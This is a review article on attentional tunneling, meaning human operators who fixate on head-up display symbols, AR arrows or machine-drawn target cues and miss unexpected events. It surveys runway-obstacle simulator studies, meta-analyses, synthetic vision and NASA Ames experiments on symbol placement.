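# Attentional tunneling from automated target cues and head-up overlays

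## Head-up overlays, target cues and what tunneling means

Attentional tunneling is the tendency to keep attention on one display, object or task for longer than is justified, given the consequences of missing other things. Older papers call it cognitive tunneling or cognitive capture. Researchers in aviation and military psychology have studied it mostly in people who see imagery overlaid on their view of the world: pilots reading flight data from a glass plate in front of the windscreen, soldiers whose visors show an arrow pointing to a suspected enemy, and, more recently, people wearing augmented reality headsets. The imagery usually helps with the task it was designed for. More than forty years of experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it also makes people miss important things in plain sight, and how often.

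### Displays, symbols and cues

A head-up display (HUD) projects symbols onto a fixed sheet of glass in front of a pilot or driver. A pilot on final approach looks through the glass at the runway and sees the airspeed overlaid on the scene. A helmet-mounted or head-mounted display (HMD) shows the symbols on a visor or eyepiece instead, so they stay in view wherever the wearer looks. A soldier who turns to scan a treeline can still see the compass heading. Researchers call the symbols the near domain and the world behind them the far domain. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, sort displays by how the two domains line up.

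Conformal, or world-referenced, symbols stay on their object in the scene as the head or the vehicle moves. The usual example is the artificial horizon on a HUD, a line that lies along the real horizon and tilts with it when the aircraft banks. Screen-referenced symbols sit at a fixed place on the display wherever the viewer looks. A heading readout, for example, stays in place while its digits change as the aircraft turns. Conformal symbols require more capable equipment, particularly on a helmet. According to the National Research Council's *Helmet-Mounted Display Technology and Human Factors* (1995), a helmet-mounted system has to track the helmet's position and tie the display to a stable reference in the world.

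A cue is a mark that a machine draws to show the estimated location of a target. It may be an arrow, a highlight, or a reticle (a sighting mark that settles on the object). A target box is a cue used on video, where software detects or tracks an object and draws a rectangle or bracket around it. In drone footage, for example, a bracket might surround a white van and move with it down the road. The box and the van are in the same picture on one screen, with no glass and no outside view, and the far domain is whatever the camera shows.

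Designers lay symbols over the scene mainly to save time. A pilot who reads instruments on a panel has to look down, refocus, look up and refocus again. An overlay removes the glance, and collimated optics, which make the symbols appear as far away as the scene, remove the refocusing. The National Research Council panel put a glance at about 250 milliseconds and a change of focus at up to two seconds, while Yeh and colleagues cite up to four seconds. On either figure, most of the potential saving comes from not refocusing. A target box on video can't save time in either way, because the viewer's eyes are already on the screen, so its benefit has to come from faster search.

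That benefit is large. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) seated 25 participants among 32 small objects built from toy blocks and spread through 180 degrees around the chair. Each participant wore a HoloLens 2, a see-through headset from Microsoft, and looked for one object per trial. Without help they took 10.2 seconds on average. With a world-referenced arrow that pointed to the target they took 4.87 seconds, and their error rate fell from 18.8% to 7.3%. A small overhead map, fixed on the display with the target highlighted, reduced the time only to 6.67 seconds; its users had to translate the overhead view into a direction in the room. The arrow was never wrong in this experiment, so the results overstate how much a less reliable arrow would help.

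The same group explains the gain with the proximity compatibility principle, which holds that information a person must combine is best placed close together, while information that need not be combined may be better apart. The overlay helps when a person has to match an arrow to the object it points at, because that task requires combining the two. When the person is watching for something the arrow does not mark, there is nothing to combine and the arrow is clutter.

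### Tunneling, inattentional blindness and automation bias

Most later work uses a definition from Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist who has co-written a good part of this literature. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) treats tunneling as one cause of breakdowns in how people manage several tasks. In his definition, people tunnel when they stay with a single source of information, a single explanation of what is wrong or a single aim "for a duration that is longer than optimal" (quoted in Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016, *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*). The optimal duration depends on how much they can expect to lose by ignoring other events, explanations and tasks.

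This definition covers more than displays. Wickens lists head-up location and compelling three-dimensional displays among the conditions that produce tunneling, but also fault-finding and complacency about automation. The classic example involves no overlay. *Executive Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, recounts how the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet in 1972 became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that they were unaware of an audible alert before the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

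The definition also includes a standard for what a person should have done. Someone who watches one display for ten minutes while nothing important can happen elsewhere is not tunneling. Shorter definitions tend to omit this standard. *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems* (Peillard, Cunin and colleagues, 2024) describes operators who "focus excessively" on one task or channel while neglecting others, but doesn't specify what counts as excessive. Research on cues has narrowed the term in a different way. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation at Colorado State University, defines tunneling in this setting as the failure to detect an uncued, high-priority target when the machine has cued a less important one. Such failures are easy to count, but this definition replaces the duration of attention with a missed target, and a person can miss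 a target for reasons other than having looked at something else for too long.

Inattentional blindness is the concept closest to attentional tunneling. Kennedy (2021) defines it as the failure to notice a clearly viewable but unexpected event when attention is elsewhere. In the famous demonstration, many people watching a film of a basketball game do not see a person in a gorilla suit walk through. The viewers had not been told to watch for the gorilla, and missing it did them no harm. Automation bias is a different failure, in which a person accepts what the machine indicates without checking it against the scene.

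Suppose an operator is searching drone video for a missile launcher, with orders to treat any ambulance in the area as more important, and software draws a box on the video.

- The box is on a farm lorry, and the operator reports a launcher. That is automation bias. The machine was wrong and the operator believed it.
- The box is on a real launcher. The operator keeps watching it and does not see the ambulance parked beside it. The machine was right about the launcher, and the error lies in what the operator neglected. That is tunneling.
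- The box is on a real launcher, and the operator fails to notice a hot-air balloon drifting across the picture. The balloon was no part of the job. That is inattentional blindness, and on Wickens's definition it need not be tunneling.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, refers to blindness in its title but concludes that task-relevant cues lead to attentional tunneling that impairs the search for uncued targets. Tunneling can also be hard to distinguish from automation bias. Warden counts two kinds of cue error, marking the wrong object and failing to mark a priority target. An operator who overlooks the ambulance may have been absorbed in the launcher, or may have assumed that the software would box anything important. The second explanation is a form of misplaced trust, which an experimenter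 can reduce by telling participants beforehand that the machine will not mark the priority target.

### The arithmetic of a search that stops

A simple model explains why a cue saves time, and also why some misses should follow from it even if attention never lingers anywhere. When a target looks much like the objects around it, people tend to inspect the objects one after another until they find it. The expected search time is then

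ST = a + nT/2

where n is the number of non-target objects, T is the time needed to inspect one of them and reject it, and a is a constant for confirming the target and making the response. The division by two is there because the searcher will on average come upon the target after inspecting half the field. A perfect cue removes the hunt. Only the marked object needs inspection, and the time falls to a + T, however crowded the scene.

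Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, took values for the constants from the HoloLens experiment: a = 4.6 seconds and T = 0.29 seconds. An unaided search should take 4.6 + (10 × 0.29)/2 = 6.05 seconds with 10 objects and 4.6 + (40 × 0.29)/2 = 10.4 seconds with 40. A cued search should take 4.6 + 0.29 = 4.89 seconds in both cases, so the cue should save about 1.2 seconds with 10 objects and 5.5 seconds with 40.

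The model fits the data only roughly. For the 32 objects in the actual room, the two constants give 9.2 seconds, about a second less than participants took, and solving from the measured averages gives a T nearer 0.36. The model also leaves out targets that draw the eye directly because of their colour or size. It is still good enough to show how the saving grows with the number of objects.

A self-terminating search ends at the first find, so the searcher can't be sure that nothing else of interest is present. To be sure, the searcher has to examine everything. Warden gives the time for that as a + nT, in which each added object adds twice as much time as it does in a self-terminating search.

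| Type of search | 10 objects | 40 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue, stops at the marked object | 4.89 s | 4.89 s |
| Unaided, stops at the first find | 6.05 s | 10.4 s |
| Every object examined | 7.5 s | 16.2 s |

If a second important object is placed at random in the field of 40, an unaided searcher who stops at the first find has an even chance of coming across it, while a searcher who goes straight to the cued object and stops has, on this model, no chance. Peripheral vision will narrow that gap in a real scene, but people with cues should still miss more, because the cue saves time they would otherwise have spent looking at other things. A higher miss rate with cues may therefore come from stopping early, even if attention never locks onto the cued object. Counts of misses alone cannot separate these two explanations, but records of where people looked, and for how long, could.

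The constant a accounts for 4.6 of the 4.89 seconds of a cued search. Part of that time is spent comparing the marked object with the one the searcher has in mind. A person in a hurry can shorten this part only by skipping the comparison, which is how automation bias begins.

### Where people look, and what a fair test needs

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) uses a model of pilots' eye movements called SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is chiefly a place's contrast with its background, and effort is the distance the eye or head has to travel to look there. Expectancy is how likely the viewer thinks it is that something will happen there. Value is the priority of the task that the place serves, multiplied by the relevance of an event there to that task. The model weights each term, then adds salience, expectancy and value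 and subtracts effort. A flashing red warning light is salient and valuable but may be unexpected. An aircraft straying onto the runway may be neither salient nor expected, even though it is extremely valuable to notice.

A cue affects nearly all of these factors at once. The mark makes its object more salient, reduces the effort of finding it and leads the viewer to expect a target there. An unmarked ambulance can attract attention only through its value, which has little effect on a viewer who doesn't expect an ambulance.

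Expectancy alone strongly affects detection, with or without an overlay. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight-simulator studies and found that pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when an earlier surprise had made them more alert. Some of that gap may arise because more of the first-surprise studies used a three-dimensional guidance display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. Still, in a test that compares a common, cued target with a rare, uncued one, the rare target will be harder to detect regardless of the cue's effect.

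So a test for tunneling should compare detection of the same rare object with a cue elsewhere in the scene and with no cue anywhere. The object must also be visible. In the 1990s, leaders of an American infantry squad trying out experimental equipment told the National Research Council panel that they had failed to see an ambush target that appeared several times, although they were watching the area diligently. The panel offered narrowed attention as one possible explanation. But the helmet displays it described had a small field of view and poor resolution, so the squad may have been unable to make the target out. Finally, observers must know that the object matters, because otherwise ignoring it is a sensible way to do the task.

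Warden built these conditions into the dissertation's first experiment. Participants searched outdoor scenes for a routine target, a rock or a piece of metal, which the machine usually cued. On 17% of trials the scene also held an explosive device. The machine never cued this device, but participants were told that it might occasionally appear and that it took precedence over the routine target. Yeh and colleagues used much the same design in 1998, with a hidden nuclear device.

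Telling people what to look for also raises their expectancy, which removes some of the surprise that leads to real accidents. An experimenter can surprise each participant perhaps only once, as Begault and colleagues note of studies of inattentional blindness, and so has to draw conclusions from very few observations.

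## The runway obstacle experiments

The experiment that started this line of research included very few observations of the runway obstacle event that made it famous. It came out of a joint programme in which NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to establish whether airliners should carry head-up displays (HUDs). Military pilots had long used HUDs, mainly to aim weapons. In civil transport, Lauber, Bray and colleagues (1982), in *An Operational Evaluation of Head-Up Displays for Civil Transport Operations*, knew of only two applications, both electromechanical sights with a narrow purpose. The hope was that a HUD would help pilots at the end of an approach through cloud, when they switch from flying by instruments to flying by the view outside. There was also a worry that pilots might fix on one of two superimposed sources of information and shut out the other, which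 *The Role of Cognitive Switching in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, 1979) traces to a 1968 paper.

### Still slides and a blocked runway

Fischer began with still pictures. Twelve airline pilots saw a brief flash of a runway photograph, a set of HUD symbols or the two superimposed, and then answered two questions. The questions about the photograph were which airport it showed and whether there was another aircraft in the sky. The pilots answered these as well with the symbols on top as without them, but adding the photograph reduced correct answers about the symbols by 5%. The pilots knew the questions before each slide, and six of the 24 photographs contained an aircraft, so they never had to notice anything they weren't already looking for.

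Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, added an unexpected obstacle on the runway. Eight airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator with a fixed cockpit, 18 with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. They flew through low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On some approaches, the experimenters shifted the HUD symbols out of line with the scene or bent the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway. On some, a wide-body jet appeared to be taxiing into takeoff position on the runway ahead as the pilot came in to land.

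Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the jet with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots flying with the HUD never saw the jet, and the 4.13-second average probably leaves them out because they had no response time. Yet in every condition, pilots held the flight path better with the HUD than with the conventional instruments, both vertically and laterally.

The bent-beam test is a useful comparison because its HUD symbols also conflicted with the outside scene. When the runway came into view, it was well to one side of where the instruments had led the pilots to expect it. Seven of the eight pilots reported that they abandoned the HUD and steered by what they saw outside. A 1983 test was almost identical, except that it used Boeing 727s and holographic displays. It led the engineer George Boucek to the same view, that pilots respond quickly to the real world once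 it appears. Long (1994) recounts both tests in a University of Illinois master's thesis, *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, and infers that a HUD might trap attention only when what is outside is less conspicuous than a whole runway in the wrong place.

The obstacle result is weak evidence. Fischer and colleagues applied no statistical test to it, and Long found that the data could hardly have supported one. An experimenter had pointed out the jet to two of the pilots, which left two unprompted trials without the HUD and four with it. Six pilots can be divided into groups of two and four in 15 ways. So even if both pilots without the HUD had responded faster than all four with it, chance would produce that order one time in 15, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20. If the average of 1.75 seconds includes the prompted trials, it is too low.

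The two displays also differed in format and optical distance. The conventional instruments were dials on a panel about a metre away, while the HUD had integrated, computer-drawn symbols focused in the distance. The difference in optical distance can't explain the result, since it should have helped the pilots with the HUD, who did not have to refocus. The difference in format might explain it. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that late in the approach the HUD was the most accurate guidance its users had, while pilots with dials got their best guidance from the view outside. The pilots with dials therefore had good reason to look at the runway sooner. In *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, a companion report on eight 727 pilots who each flew 31 approaches, all but one kept flying with the display after coming out below the cloud, which fits this account.

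That complicates the use of the word "tunneling." A pilot who keeps following the best available guidance on a turbulent approach is acting sensibly. Whether the pilot does so for too long depends on how often an airliner is actually on the runway, which the experiments can't show because the experimenters put it there.

NASA and the FAA then ran a larger evaluation, in which Lauber and colleagues had ten airline captains fly two kinds of HUD and the conventional panel in a moving simulator, with an abnormal event planned for one approach in six. Across the three displays, 13 approaches ended with an obstruction on the runway, and the captains broke off the landing every time. They broke off less than 3% of the approaches with nothing abnormal, so a general readiness to abandon landings doesn't explain this result. But with 13 obstructions among ten captains, at least one captain met the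 obstruction more than once, and all of them had learned to expect trouble of some kind. Lauber and colleagues thought the cases too few for rigorous analysis. Eight of the captains judged the better of the two HUDs superior to the panel for dealing with obstructions, because they were already looking out at the runway. Several complained that symbols cluttered the view, or that a command dot on the other HUD distracted them from the runway.

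### What a HUD does for flying

The evidence from ordinary approaches favours the HUD fairly consistently, and this benefit has to be weighed against any increase in missed obstacles. The captains in the NASA and FAA evaluation followed the radio beam more closely with either HUD than with the panel, though the gain was small because they already flew very well with the panel. The shortest, longest and hardest of more than 300 landings were all made without a HUD.

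The larger gain is in bad weather. A HUD can show a flight path marker, a symbol that lies on the point the aircraft is heading for. The pilot steers until the marker sits on the end of the runway. Zuschlag reviewed HUD research for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center in *Issues and Research Needs Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays*. According to that review, pilots flying this way were accurate enough that by 1989 regulators had certified HUD-equipped airliners to land in Category IIIA conditions, in which a pilot may see less than 1,200 feet along the runway. Flight Safety Foundation's *Head-up Guidance System Technology (HGST)* (1991) concluded from a contracted study that jets with head-up guidance and properly trained crews would have significantly fewer accidents.

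HUDs have drawbacks unrelated to tunneling. Zuschlag writes that in an extreme attitude, the pitch lines can move across a HUD too fast to read, and that without colour or shading on the display, a steep nose-down attitude can look much like a steep nose-up one. More recently, *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* reported that 12 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator had a lower workload with a HUD in all but one engine-fire scenario.

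### The same symbols, head-up or head-down

Christopher Wickens's group at Illinois tried to separate the effect of the symbols' position from the effects of their format and focus. In 1991 Larish and Wickens stacked two monitors 24 degrees apart, put lenses in front of both to make each appear far away, and showed the same instruments on one or the other. When flying head-up, pilots responded faster to a master warning light but more slowly to an unexpected wind shear warning and to an aircraft on the runway. Larish and Wickens proposed that the head-up position speeds the detection of expected events and slows the detection of unexpected ones. The simulation was crude, however, and the group repeated the work in 1993 with a wide, detailed outside view. Pilots then took 22.47 seconds to respond to the runway event head-up and 16.25 seconds head-down, but the difference was not statistically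 reliable. In Long's view, such slow responses meant the event had been ambiguous.

Long's experiment, which Wickens and Long published in 1995, is the most careful of the set. Thirty-two licensed pilots, with between 70 and 4,250 hours of flying, sat three metres from a large screen that showed the outside scene and the flight symbols. On head-up trials the symbols lay over the part of the scene where the runway would appear. On head-down trials the same symbols sat 13 degrees lower, in a black area shaped like an instrument panel. The scene and symbols were at the same distance, so the pilots did not have to refocus. Half the pilots had a conformal set, in which a drawn runway overlaid the one in the scene. The other half had conventional crossed needles that moved with the aircraft's position but did not line up with anything in the scene.

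Each pilot flew 36 approaches over two days. The cloud base and visibility varied so that pilots could not know when, or whether, the runway would appear. On the last approach, a wide-body airliner taxied into takeoff position on the runway. Long measured the time from when the pilot came out of the cloud to when the pilot opened the throttle fully and raised the nose to go around. The cloud base on this approach was at 220 feet. An aircraft flying the standard glidepath at 90 knots descends about eight feet a second, so the pilots had a little under half a minute before touchdown.

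The head-up pilots were slower to go around, F(1,21) = 4.8, p < .04. F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and the p-value means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The thesis gives the mean times only in a graph. The finding matters because the symbols and the focus were the same for both groups, so neither objection to the 1980 displays applies.

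The result still depends on which pilots were included in the analysis. Before running the test, Long excluded seven of the 32 pilots based on a questionnaire. One had taken part in the 1991 study and was not surprised. The other six said that they had seen the airliner and deliberately waited, because they had several seconds to find out whether it would take off and clear the runway. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure how long pilots took to notice the airliner. But a pilot who noticed it late might prefer to remember having waited, and the pilots who stayed in the analysis may also have hesitated a little. The time to a go-around includes the time taken to decide, so some of the 22 seconds in the 1993 experiment may also have been deliberate waiting.

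The exclusions were also uneven. Long's reported degrees of freedom imply that 14 of the 16 pilots with crossed needles remained, but only 11 of the 16 with the drawn runway. The head-up delay was just short of significance in the first group (p < .06) and far from significant in the second (p < .47). Long took this as evidence that conformal symbols protect a pilot from capture. But a direct test found no reliable difference in the delay between the two symbol sets (p < .27), and Long's results section describes the effect as about equal in both. There is much stronger evidence that conformal symbols improve steering. Both groups held the flight path better head-up before the aircraft left the cloud, but only pilots with the drawn runway kept that advantage afterward. With the runway in view, both groups also held their airspeed less accurately head-up than head-down.

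Long attributed the slower response more to clutter, the difficulty of picking something out from behind or beside other marks, than to the symbols holding attention. Whether clutter is distinct from tunneling depends on why an overlay and a scene compete, which NASA researchers later tested directly.

A test in a real aircraft gave the opposite result. Richard Newman, of the consultancy Crew Systems, told Long about a certification trial for the FAA in which two-pilot crews flew a Beechcraft King Air with a HUD at the left seat only. On some approaches there was something on the runway, and the pilots with the HUD noted it first, by a statistically significant margin. The trial is weak evidence because its details were proprietary and pilots in the two seats may have had different jobs during the approach, but Long still took it seriously. Pilots may find it easier to tell the symbols from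 the scene in an aircraft, where green lines overlay real ground, than in a simulator, where both are computer graphics with similar brightness and texture.

Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, cite a military report on a real flight in which the pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The investigators named the HUD as a contributing factor. They thought its excessive brightness and too many symbols had probably fixed the pilot's attention on the display.

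### Pooling the studies

In 1998 Fadden, Ververs and Wickens combined the results of the HUD experiments in a meta-analysis. The fuller version, *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays* (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000), covers every study they could find that compared presenting the same information head-up and head-down. Performance was better with HUDs on most tasks. The exceptions were following a path in cruise flight and detecting events on final approach, where the HUD was worse only when the events were entirely unexpected. Performance was also better with conformal symbols than with non-conformal ones.

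Zuschlag's review is more favourable, concluding that pilots generally detect outside events as fast with a HUD as without one, or faster. The two accounts can be reconciled because most detection experiments use events that the pilot is waiting for. In the first of two experiments by Wickens and Ververs, 20 pilots flew a simulated cruise and pressed a button whenever another aircraft appeared ahead, which happened 72 times over about five and a half hours. They detected the aircraft more readily with the symbols head-up than head-down, even though each aircraft first appeared behind the symbols. The second experiment, with better equipment and equal contrast in the two positions, also favoured the HUD. The pilots in this task expected to see aircraft, and for expected events the benefit of already looking in the right direction outweighs the clutter.

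In the second experiment, pilots still detected fewer events when the display carried extra information, though dimming the extra symbols made the drop smaller for aircraft outside. Zuschlag reports that, as a rule of thumb, designers therefore put on a HUD only what the pilot must consult repeatedly for the task at hand. Zuschlag also limits the favourable verdict to symbols drawn as thin lines. A HUD that fills the glass with a camera or radar picture may hide much more of the outside view.

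Wickens and colleagues later pooled 25 simulator studies, and the results partly contradicted the pattern. The table gives the proportion of unusual events that pilots missed.

| Events | Missed with a HUD | Missed without a HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First surprise of the experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Events after an earlier surprise | 40% | 28% |

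The top row agrees with the 1980 experiment, and the difference is statistically significant. The bottom two rows do not fit the meta-analysis of 2000. In them, the HUD looks worse for events that followed an earlier surprise and better for true surprises, though the second difference is not reliable (p = .17). Wickens and colleagues again suspect the three-dimensional guidance display, which several of the studies without a HUD used. If they are right, the comparison is weak evidence about HUDs themselves.

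Pooled results like these depend on which studies go in which cell. In the paper with the table's figures, pilots missed 29% of events outside and 39% of events in the cockpit. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project and year, gives 55% outside and 19% in the cockpit. The meta-analysis of 2000 compared head-up and head-down displays with equivalent information, so it deserves more weight on this point, though its evidence on complete surprises can't be extensive.

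Research on newer displays has produced a compatible result. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) pooled 82 effects from 17 studies of overlaid and separate displays. Overlays made people faster, without reducing accuracy, when the task required them to combine the display with the scene. People were more accurate with separate displays when the task required attention to only the display or only the scene, and noticing a jet on the runway requires attention only to the scene.

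### Synthetic vision and the highway in the sky

The guidance display that complicates the pooled figures is part of synthetic vision, in which a computer draws the terrain ahead as it would look in clear weather, usually on a screen in the instrument panel. Many versions add a "highway in the sky", a tunnel of boxes along the planned route that the pilot flies through. The tunnel makes a curved approach in cloud unusually easy to fly, and researchers began to ask whether it took up too much of the pilot's attention.

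Wickens and Alexander (2009) brought together simulator studies from two NASA centres and Illinois in which something unexpected obstructed or endangered the flight path. Pilots missed such events often enough to cause concern, and missed more when a compelling three-dimensional cockpit display attracted their attention. In the conference paper by Wickens, Hooey and their colleagues, pilots flying with a highway display missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window, compared with 26% for pilots without one. That gap is much larger than any in the pooled HUD data.

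Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, expected the same result but found the opposite. Forty instrument-rated pilots flew three curved approaches over mountains in simulated cloud, all with synthetic terrain on the panel. Half had the tunnel. The other half had a baseline display, with guidance commands on a separate panel and the remaining information on instruments around the screen. On the third approach, a storm on the weather map changed direction without warning. Half of each group had only the moving map to alert them, while the other half also heard about the storm from air traffic control. Afterwards, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change.

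| Cue to the weather change | Tunnel display | Baseline display |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 4 of 10 noticed | 0 of 10 noticed |
| Map and radio call | 8 of 10 noticed | 4 of 10 noticed |

Overall, 12 of the 20 pilots with the tunnel noticed, compared with 4 of the 20 without it (p < .01). The pilots with the tunnel also flew far more accurately, straying 14.8 metres from the path on average, compared with 202.6 metres for those without it. Iani and Wickens concluded that worries about how compelling the tunnel is may have been exaggerated.

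Judging by the accuracy figures, the most likely explanation is that the tunnel freed attention for other things, while pilots without it were 200 metres off course and busy collecting guidance from several places. The measure is weak because it depends on what pilots remembered or were willing to admit at the end of the session. Half of the pilots had also heard about the storm over the radio, and some of them may have acted on the call without noticing that the storm on the map had turned. Neither problem clearly biases the results in favour of the tunnel.

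The idea of a compelling display can also be circular, as *Task Management in Aviation*, the 2007 journal version of the experiment, warns. If a task counts as compelling because people are hard to interrupt while doing it, then its being compelling can't explain why they were hard to interrupt. Researchers can avoid this by saying beforehand which features make a display compelling. Iani and Wickens did so when they chose the tunnel, and their prediction failed on that test.

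The result need not contradict the high miss rates for events outside the window, because the weather map was on the same screen as the terrain, in the lower right corner. A tunnel that keeps a pilot's eyes on the panel should make changes there easier to notice and a radio mast outside harder to notice. Where pilots were looking is therefore enough to explain much of the synthetic vision evidence, but it cannot explain the 1980 results, because those pilots were looking straight at the runway. None of the pooled studies displayed a tunnel on a HUD, so we can't tell from them how many unexpected events a pilot would miss with the tunnel drawn over the real view.

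## NASA experiments on why overlay and scene compete

In a 1985 test similar to the 1980 runway experiment, six of eight pilots using a HUD never saw the jet, a starker result than in 1980, according to Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (1993) in *Head-Up Displays*. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California tried to find out why people can look straight at something through symbols and not notice it. They considered three explanations, which predict different results when a designer moves the symbols or changes how they behave.

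One explanation is optical. A HUD's lenses make the symbols appear far away, but the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe argued in 1987 that the pilot's eyes drift toward their resting focus, which is much nearer, and the runway blurs. In McCann and Foyle's account of the argument, in *Scene-linked Symbology to Improve Situation Awareness* (1995), small things such as dirt on the glass keep the pilot aware that the symbols are close. If Roscoe was right, the problem should disappear when the symbols and the scene are on the same screen, at the same distance from the eye.

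Another possibility is that attention covers a region of space, like a spotlight, and that people take in everything inside that region together. If so, symbols should cause less trouble the closer they are to what the pilot needs to see.

The Ames group instead favored the idea that attention selects objects. On this theory, the visual system first sorts the view into groups that share a color, texture or motion, and attention then goes to one group at a time. HUD symbols are usually bright green, and most of them stay still while the ground moves behind them, so they form one group and the world forms another. A pilot has to shift attention away from the symbols to see the runway, however close together the two are. The distance between them should therefore make no difference, but symbols that move with the ground should help.

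### Altitude digits and a path on the ground

Foyle, Sanford and McCann (1991), in *Attentional Issues in Superimposed Flight Symbology*, tested the optical explanation by showing everything on one 19-inch monitor. Eight college-age men used a joystick to fly over a winding path of small pyramids while simulated gusts pushed them up, down and sideways. They had to stay above the path and hold an altitude of 100 feet, and were told the two tasks were equally important. The screen showed the altitude in digits on half of the 64 flights. On half, buildings beside the path were exactly 100 feet tall, so anyone at the right altitude was level with the roofs.

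With the digits on, the men held their altitude better but strayed further from the path (p < .05 for each). The roofs also improved altitude control and did not measurably worsen path following. The result for the digits matched a 1989 experiment by Brickner, in which people flew a simulated helicopter around pylons. A digital altitude readout helped them hold their height, but they hit more pylons and missed more gaps.

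The overlay and scene required the same focus, so a difference in focus can't explain these results or the slow go-arounds in Long's landing experiment, where McCann and Foyle put the head-up delay at 2.5 seconds. Sanford and colleagues also cite a 1991 study by Sheehy and Gish that found no shift in focus when people used a HUD. Overlay and scene compete even without blur, though blur could add to the problem in a real cockpit.

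The trade-off could also arise because people who can read their altitude to the nearest foot see more errors to correct, and correcting them takes effort away from following the path. The roofs are evidence against this, since they improved altitude control without worsening path-following. In a later experiment that McCann and Foyle describe, virtual buildings improved altitude control as much as the digits did, again without worsening path-following.

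### Moving the digits away from the path

The next experiment tested the spotlight idea against the object idea. In *Attentional Effects with Superimposed Symbology*, Foyle, McCann and colleagues (1993) had 14 men fly the same kind of course with the altitude digits over the path, or about 8 or 16 degrees of visual angle away from it. Sanford and colleagues report the same experiment, so the two papers count once. The digits improved altitude control equally in all three places, but the men followed the path less accurately only when the digits lay over it.

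This is the opposite of what should happen if attention works like a spotlight. The strict object theory doesn't fit either, because the digits were just as separate from the ground at 16 degrees as at zero. Foyle and colleagues suggested that eye movements make the difference. A person has to look away from the path to read digits that are elsewhere and then look back at it, but nothing prompts the person to switch attention back to the path when the digits are on top of it.

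The digits might also have hidden the path. To check, the group ran 30 more men with a readout directly over the path. Ten saw their altitude, ten saw a changing compass reading they had been told to ignore, and ten saw a number that never changed. Only the altitude readout made path following worse. The other numbers covered as much of the screen, so the decline came from using the readout.

The comparison of positions was still flawed because the digits away from the path had appeared against a plain, static sky, while the digits over the path had moving ground behind them. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, matched the brightness of sky and ground and added a position low on the screen, against the ground but far from the path. Thirty-two men flew 90 courses each, and the analysis used the last 40, by which time the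 men had stopped improving.

| Position of the altitude digits | Path following, compared with no digits |
|---|---|
| Over the path | Worse (p = .08) |
| 7.7 degrees above | No reliable difference |
| 15.4 degrees away, lower left | No reliable difference |
| 15.4 degrees away, upper left | Better (p < .001) |

The p-value in the top row is for a two-tailed test. Foyle and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which brings it under .05, reasoning that earlier studies had predicted the direction. There is much stronger evidence that path following was worse with the digits over the path than with the digits in any of the other three places (p < .01). With the digits over the path, people held their altitude more accurately than with the digits low or just above the path, but by less than one foot.

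That comparison also suggests that the trade-off was more than a sensible division of effort. When the same digits were a few degrees away, the same people kept nearly all of the benefit with no loss of steering accuracy. So they were using the overlaid digits inefficiently, though a steering error is very different from failing to see an airliner.

Foyle and colleagues concluded that designers can eliminate tunneling by keeping symbols more than 8 degrees from the relevant part of the scene. The experiment had no position between zero and 7.7 degrees, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. The advice is also hard to follow on a landing, when the runway is near the middle of the view and some symbols have to be there too.

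### How long it takes to switch

Timing the switch between symbols and scene tests the object theory more directly. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, had 20 students watch, but not fly, 576 short approaches to a runway drawn in yellow with blue HUD symbols over it. On each approach, the students looked for a three-letter code, which appeared on the HUD in half of the session and on the runway in the other half. IFR (instrument flight rules) meant that the answer would be among shapes on the HUD, and VFR (visual flight rules) meant that it would be among similar shapes on the runway. The shapes appeared a quarter of a second after the code. A diamond meant land and a stop sign meant go around.

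When the answer was on the runway, students took 148 milliseconds longer if they had just read the code on the HUD than if they had read it on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD added 63 milliseconds. The experimenters had roughly equalized the distances and the sizes of the shapes, so the extra time probably came from moving attention between the two groups. When the code and the answer were in the same group, a contradictory shape in the other group barely affected the students' speed, so they seem to have ignored it.

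A delay of 148 milliseconds is about 6% of the 2.5-second delay in Long's landing experiment. McCann and colleagues argue that the delay would be longer in a cockpit, where pilots are busy flying and don't know when they will need to switch. They may be right, but the two delays also measure different things. The students knew from the code that they had to look at the runway, and the experiment timed how long they took to do so. A pilot who misses a jet has had no such instruction and may never start to switch.

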